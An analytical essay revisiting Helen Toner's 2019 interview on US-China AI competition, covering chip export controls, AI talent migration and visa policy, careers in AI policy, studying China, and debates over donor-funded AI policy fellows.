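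Toner told Wiblin in 2025 that the American government had kept changing its answer on whether chips are vital to security. It first cited China's military and human rights abuses, but a drone carries a small chip, and surveillance by face or voice recognition doesn't need a huge data centre. It then said it wanted to stop China from building very advanced AI, which she thought made more sense. Later David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, defined winning as having a larger share of the chip market, and by that definition the US wins by selling China more chips.

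Toner treated US restrictions on chips separately from restrictions on the machines that make them. She asked what a country would do if a supplier refused to sell to it. If the product were light bulbs, the country would get them somewhere else. But only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and a rival would struggle to replace it. She called the case for controlling this equipment "really solid" and was less sure about the chips. CSET's early research had focused on the equipment, so she was partly defending her own organisation's work. She also criticised the result, saying officials had granted many licences and let the equipment controls slip while everyone argued about chips.

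The chip controls leave researchers free to publish, so they avoid most of the resentment that Toner feared. A chip is also much more like the "widget" in her testimony than AI research is, because it is a physical object that only a few companies make and that officials can at least try to count.

The evidence suggests that the controls have made computing power scarcer in China without stopping Chinese progress. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia sells millions. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge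 amounts to research. Lin had no reason to make American policy look effective, so his complaint is fairly good evidence that the shortage is real.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay just within the 2022 export limits. The Commerce Department closed that loophole in 2023. Smugglers also got chips through, and in December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million worth. On the same day, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a much stronger chip than the rules had allowed, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Because the rules have changed so often, nobody can say with much confidence how much they account for Chinese models' lag of about seven months.

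The Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying some of the chips that the US was willing to sell them. Toner thought in 2025 that this might be a bargaining position. She doubted that the US chip controls had greatly surprised Chinese leaders, since they had assumed by 2015 that the US would one day cut them off and that they would need their own suppliers.

### The inventor chart

Toner thought the competition for AI talent was America's to lose. While living in Beijing, she had asked two machine-learning students at Tsinghua, one of China's best universities, where they hoped to spend the summer. Both assumed that American companies offered the best internships and that they probably wouldn't get one.

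According to her written testimony, 59 percent of computer scientists in the US with doctorates were born abroad, and more than 85 percent of Chinese and Indian doctoral students in computing and engineering planned to stay in the country after finishing. The second figure reflects only plans, but Kerr and colleagues cite an estimate that 65 to 70 percent of people who came to the US for a doctorate, in any subject, were still there five years after getting it.

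She also attached a chart from *Global Talent Flows* because it was "really visually striking". It compares how many inventors each country gained or lost through migration, with the United States as a huge spike at one end. Reading the chart by eye, she said that China was losing around 50,000 people a year and the US was gaining around 190,000.

The "a year" appears to be a mistake. The chart's caption gives its period as 2000 to 2010, and the text of the paper says it builds on international patent filings from 2001 to 2010. Neither mentions a yearly rate. If the totals cover the whole period, the averages are far smaller:

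| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Toner's reading of the chart | +190,000 | −50,000 |
| Yearly average over 10 years (2001–2010) | +19,000 | −5,000 |
| Yearly average over 11 years (2000–2010) | about +17,300 | about −4,500 |

Even these averages only approximate arrivals and departures, because international patent applications record an inventor's nationality and place of residence, not the date of the move. A Chinese citizen who moved to California in 1995 and applied for a patent in 2005 would count as a migrant in 2005.

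The correction makes the flow about a tenth as large as Toner said, but it doesn't change her main point, the comparison between countries. The US still had a very large net gain of inventors, while China had a net loss. Canada and Britain, where she expected unhappy Americans to go, attracted many inventors but lost even more, usually to the United States. Sufficiently hostile American policy could reverse that flow, but it would have to overcome a strong existing preference for the United States.

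### Where AI researchers go now

Toner hadn't seen a similar chart for AI researchers but guessed it would look much the same. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, later produced something close to one by tracing researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Among the top fifth of these researchers, 59 percent worked in the US in 2019 and 11 percent in China. By 2022 the figures were 42 and 28 percent, so the US lead had shrunk from 48 percentage points to 14.

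The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that, of 100 Chinese researchers who had been working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still doing research in the US. So the change came mainly from people who never left China, or who went home soon after their studies. Toner had said that China would gradually get better at keeping its talent, though she probably didn't expect it to happen so fast.

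In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution looked at the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, most of them for only a year. In 2019 Toner found the idea of 50,000 talented Americans moving to China "completely ludicrous", and nothing since then suggests she was wrong. But China may not need them, because a country with 1.4 billion people can build strong research teams from its own graduates, as DeepSeek largely has.

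Fewer people are also moving to the United States. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number of AI researchers and developers arriving each year had fallen by 89 percent since 2017. The country still has a very large number of them, and most stay for decades, so the total will take years to reflect the fall in arrivals. In a survey by the Institute of International Education, American universities reported 17 percent fewer new international students in autumn 2025 than a year earlier.

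### Why immigration reform stalls

Wiblin recalled the economist Tyler Cowen arguing that the US government could not be taking AI very seriously, because it had done nothing to let in more AI researchers. Toner agreed that, politics aside, changing the immigration rules was the "no-brainer". But she thought Cowen's remark was "cute" and did not reflect how government works. Someone with long experience of immigration policy had told her that any immigration bill, however small, would "snowball" into a comprehensive reform that no one wanted to deal with. Kerr and colleagues similarly write that Congress had made no major change to the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, since the early 2000s, largely because leading politicians would consider one only as part of a comprehensive reform.

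Her reply explains how Congress can fail to act on a problem that many of its members take seriously. It doesn't fully answer Cowen, since legislators sometimes get past a deadlock when they think the stakes are high enough.

CSET was therefore looking for changes that government agencies or the president could make without Congress. President Biden did this in October 2023, when he ordered agencies to make it easier for AI experts to get visas. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, and has since used the same powers mostly to restrict visas. In May 2025 his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the US would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in "critical fields", but in August Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions. Officials later explained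 that the fee did not apply to people already in the country who were changing from a student visa. This exempts many of the doctoral graduates in Toner's figures, but not researchers hired from abroad.

In October 2025, China introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers that doesn't require a job offer. It may attract few people, for the reasons Toner gave, political freedom and clean air. But she said the US would keep its advantage "if it will just maintain" its strengths, and in 2019 she looked to executive action to add to them, which a president can use just as easily to keep researchers out.

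## Influencing policy and building a career in Washington

Executive action is easy to reverse, and Wiblin asked Toner more generally whether anyone can influence policy reliably. 80,000 Hours was encouraging people to go into AI policy, and the objection he heard most often was that government is too chaotic. On this view, an adviser may foresee the immediate effect of a recommendation, but the later effects depend on so many other people that even an expert can't tell whether it will help or hurt.

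Toner thought this was a good argument against grand plans with many steps and actors. But agencies were going to act on AI anyway, for instance on self-driving cars or foreign students, and the officials responsible were overworked people with careers and families to think about. Someone who understood the technology and worked well with them could often improve a decision slightly by raising a consideration they had missed.

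This only partly answers the objection, because small changes can also have distant effects that nobody foresees. If those effects are about as likely to be good as bad, the foreseeable benefit is still a reason to act. The reply is weaker if small changes tend to make things worse later, for example if each careful restriction makes a careless one easier to pass. For instance, CSET made a case in its early research for controlling chip-making equipment, and officials then focused mostly on chips.

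### Robert Kennedy and the missile crisis

Toner's example, which she admitted was grandiose, came from Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson. After the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, President Kennedy's advisers debated whether to bomb, invade or blockade the island. As Toner remembered Caro's account, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, had significant influence simply because he thought more about civilians than the others in the room did. Wiblin and Harris linked to the biography's first volume, but the passage is in the fourth, *The Passage of Power*.

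Recordings of the meetings give this story little support. Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, points out in *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis* that Robert Kennedy did warn on the first day that air strikes would kill "an awful lot a people". But he was arguing for an invasion, which he thought would at least justify the deaths. Stern believes Caro relied on Robert Kennedy's flattering memoir, and he considers Kennedy a hawk throughout. White (2007), in *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, gives a more mixed picture. By 18 October Kennedy preferred a blockade, and the next day he argued passionately against a surprise attack that would kill thousands of Cubans. Six days later he again suggested that bombing the missile sites might be better.

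Two less famous men fit Toner's point better. On the first day, George Ball, the under secretary of state, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor, and Kennedy later acknowledged that Ball had influenced him. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, argued that a blockade would lead to negotiations, and it did. Both made arguments that changed how others saw the choice. Historians still disagree about what Robert Kennedy contributed, even though they have recordings of these meetings, and someone who improves a paragraph in a memo on AI will leave much less evidence of their influence.

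Toner did not suggest that many people get such a chance. People can look for work that lets them make small changes often, or for a position that might become important in a crisis. The crisis probably won't come, and she thought most people who took this gamble would look back and feel they hadn't accomplished much, even if it had been worth taking.

### What CSET offers busy officials

Toner expected most of CSET's value to come from researchers having the time that officials lacked to find out how things stood and work out specific options, rather than from brilliant new ideas. Ideally, an official could pick three proposals from a CSET paper and carry them out. Most projects would take several months and produce a long report with a shorter version, such as an op-ed. A new report was also a good excuse to ask for a meeting. CSET would answer narrower questions from agencies more quickly.

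A data science team supports the analysts with data from research papers, investment records, job advertisements and résumés. Toner hypothesized that intelligence agencies might overlook such sources because they are openly available. CSET's other main goal was to train people who could explain machine learning in terms familiar to an undersecretary of defense, and who might later take government jobs.

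The visa project followed this method. Officials wanted to know how the US was doing in the competition for AI talent, so CSET collected figures on where students and researchers were and how they moved. One of its fellows studied the rules in detail, including the conditions on each visa and the path from student to permanent resident. The report, *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector*, by Arnold, Heston and colleagues, came out in September 2019. According to CSET's *Restrictive Immigration Policies Threaten U.S. AI Sector*, it recommended new visa routes and fixes to existing regulations. President Biden's 2023 order made similar changes, though that doesn't show the report caused them.

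Toner gave some later examples in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025). When the Biden administration was considering limits on American investment abroad, CSET asked officials what data they had and what they would need to enforce the limits. Another agency, which was choosing terms for an influential policy document, told CSET that the center's short explainer on generative AI had directly influenced the choice. Officials also valued CSET's research on military AI because it was public, so they could share it by forwarding a link, which is hard to do with classified reports. These examples are Toner's own account, but they are modest and specific, and they fit the kind of slight improvement she had described in 2019.

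Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, asked whether good research was still enough to influence AI policy now that so much money depended on it, or whether "dark arts" were also necessary. Toner saw many options between posting a white paper online and resorting to dark arts. CSET briefs policymakers and works with their staff on legislation, and it was considering videos. She also pointed to California, where the governor vetoed a bitterly disputed AI bill in 2024 and then asked experts for a report. The next year, the legislature passed a milder bill based on that report, with much less controversy.

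By then CSET had about 50 staff, and Toner didn't want it to grow much larger because people might stop working across teams. But she wanted more research on the most advanced AI. Most of her colleagues were not "AGI-pilled", her term for people convinced that human-level AI was coming soon, but she thought researchers could now study the subject by testing existing systems and extrapolating from them.

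### Getting into the field

Toner advised people to start with the basics of machine learning, for which an online course would be enough. Next, they should "marinate in the national security world" by learning its history, its current policies and what worries the people in it. Few jobs in 2019 combined AI and security, so she suggested specialising in a more established related field, such as cybersecurity. Few people knew both AI and security well, and those who did would be strong candidates when jobs appeared.

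Anyone serious about the work would also need a graduate degree. Toner was about to start a master's in security studies at Georgetown, which she has since completed. She also recommended international relations at Johns Hopkins or a law degree. Summer internships were a good way to meet people, even if the work was often just taking notes at events. Scientists and engineers, especially those with doctorates, could apply for fellowships through the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which places scientists in policy roles, or TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices.

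She then recommended working in a government agency. At CSET she noticed a difference between people who had done so and people who hadn't. Even a job with little connection to technology could teach someone how decisions get made, though she advised checking first which later moves it would allow. It is much more useful to know who has to approve a document and what each of them wants than to say, as outsiders tend to, that "the State Department should" do something. A member of Congress, for example, wants re-election among other things. Toner, who had not worked in government herself, said she still hoped to gain this skill.

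In her 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner said that computer scientists who then learn policy were somewhat overrated. She thought newcomers should know enough mathematics and programming to have experimented with a model, so that AI doesn't seem like magic, but could combine this with almost any other expertise, including accounting or teaching. A CSET study had found that one successful military AI project needed leaders who understood government purchasing as well as technology and military operations.

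Some routes into government have narrowed. Trump froze most federal civilian hiring on his first day back in office in January 2025. A month later he abolished the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which had long brought people with new graduate degrees into agencies. In December 2025 the government announced the US Tech Force, a plan to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. Engineers may have a new route, but someone with a master's in security studies probably faces a harder search than Toner's listeners did in 2019.

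The Horizon Institute for Public Service also runs a newer fellowship. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* describes the aim as supplying government with people who understand technology. The *2026 Horizon Fellowship* offered placements of six to twelve months in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Applicants needed no policy experience, and the deadline was 28 August 2025. 80,000 Hours still recommends careers in AI policy, and in 2025 it made the risks of advanced AI its main focus.

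### Learning about China

80,000 Hours also listed "China specialist" as a priority career, but Toner didn't love the label. It suggested that knowing about China was a job in itself, and she thought people should also choose an angle, such as China's politics, economy or military policy.

Toner said that by far the best way to learn Chinese was to study in China after some preparation at home. Language programmes there had almost no entry requirements and cost around $2,000 a semester. The Yenching Academy and the Schwarzman Scholarship offered one-year master's degrees in Beijing. She said that before starting Chinese, people should ask whether they were likely to spend at least six months in the country within the next few years, because otherwise they might never get beyond stock phrases. Toner had taught herself for two or three years before she went, and by the end of her stay she could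 follow the gist of a conference but not give a talk.

The US government ended its Fulbright exchanges with China in 2020, and by early 2024 fewer than 1,000 Americans were studying there, compared with more than 10,000 before the pandemic.

Spending time in China can make it harder to get a security clearance, which is government permission to see classified information, granted after a background investigation. Toner believed that one of the investigators' biggest concerns was close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals. She hoped that people could study in China, let those contacts lapse and say so when they applied. That might satisfy an investigator, but they would lose contacts that were part of the reason for going.

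Many officials working on China had spent little or no time there. Wiblin thought this was a poor trade-off, since few Americans would come home converted to Chinese communism. Toner replied that foreign governments had long recruited Americans as spies, and not only by appealing to ideology. She guessed that the US had the balance wrong but said it was hard to judge without seeing the classified evidence.

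The Chinese government might object to a visitor too. In 2019 Toner was tweeting in support of protesters in Hong Kong, which she thought probably hurt her chances of getting a visa. She said people who wanted to spend a lot of time in China would need to censor themselves more, but she didn't expect to be one of them and would keep posting. She returned in 2025 for five days at an AI conference in Shanghai. Her visit is only weak evidence that officials overlook such remarks, because China had by then waived visas for short visits by Australians.

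Researchers can also learn a lot from a distance. CSET used language models to sort through about 2,800 of the Chinese military's AI contracts. State-owned enterprises had won the largest, but most had gone to private companies and universities outside the traditional defence industry. Toner still advised people whose interest in China began with AI to read about the Communist Party and the history of US-China relations, because otherwise their understanding would be shallow.

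### Who pays for the experts

Horizon has attracted much of the criticism of donor-funded AI staff in Washington. It started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which was also CSET's founding donor. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon's co-founder and its senior programme director had both worked at CSET. The law allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of fellows in government. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican congressional offices and six with Democratic ones. One fellow supported work on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

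Many effective altruists favour such controls. Their movement uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good, and many members fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and leaves the fellows' work to their host offices. Some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. Stretton also described the fellows as staff of the AI industry, which is exaggerated because much of the money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, and export controls cost chip companies sales.

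But donors can have influence without giving instructions. If a donor pays for the only AI expert in a senator's office, that affects which concerns the senator hears about. And Horizon doesn't need to screen applicants if many of them already come from the same circles. The effective altruism movement's website advertised the 2026 fellowship under "Global catastrophic risks".

In September 2026, after several prominent people called for slower AI development, the Trump administration took up the criticism. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that David Sacks had attacked a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) relayed the accusation that Moskovitz's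 network was behind a coordinated campaign. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made a similar case about Anthropic's allies. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), critics said the attacks were a distraction from growing public concern about AI. It is fair to ask who funds the warnings about AI, but their funding doesn't determine whether they are correct.

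When Wiblin asked Toner in 2025 whether funders influenced CSET's research, she said CSET received a lot of money from Open Philanthropy and very little from industry, and that neither could influence its findings. Funders regularly told CSET they supported it because of this independence. She added that people stop listening to an organisation that reaches the same conclusion in every paper. Companies were also hiring more lobbyists, and officials often turned to them to learn what was technically realistic. She thought CSET could give that advice without promoting a company's interests.

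Outsiders can't easily check her assurance. A funder can influence a think tank without changing any findings, by paying for research on some questions and not others. CSET's use of public data offers some protection, since anyone who suspects a slanted result can check many of the same papers and contracts.
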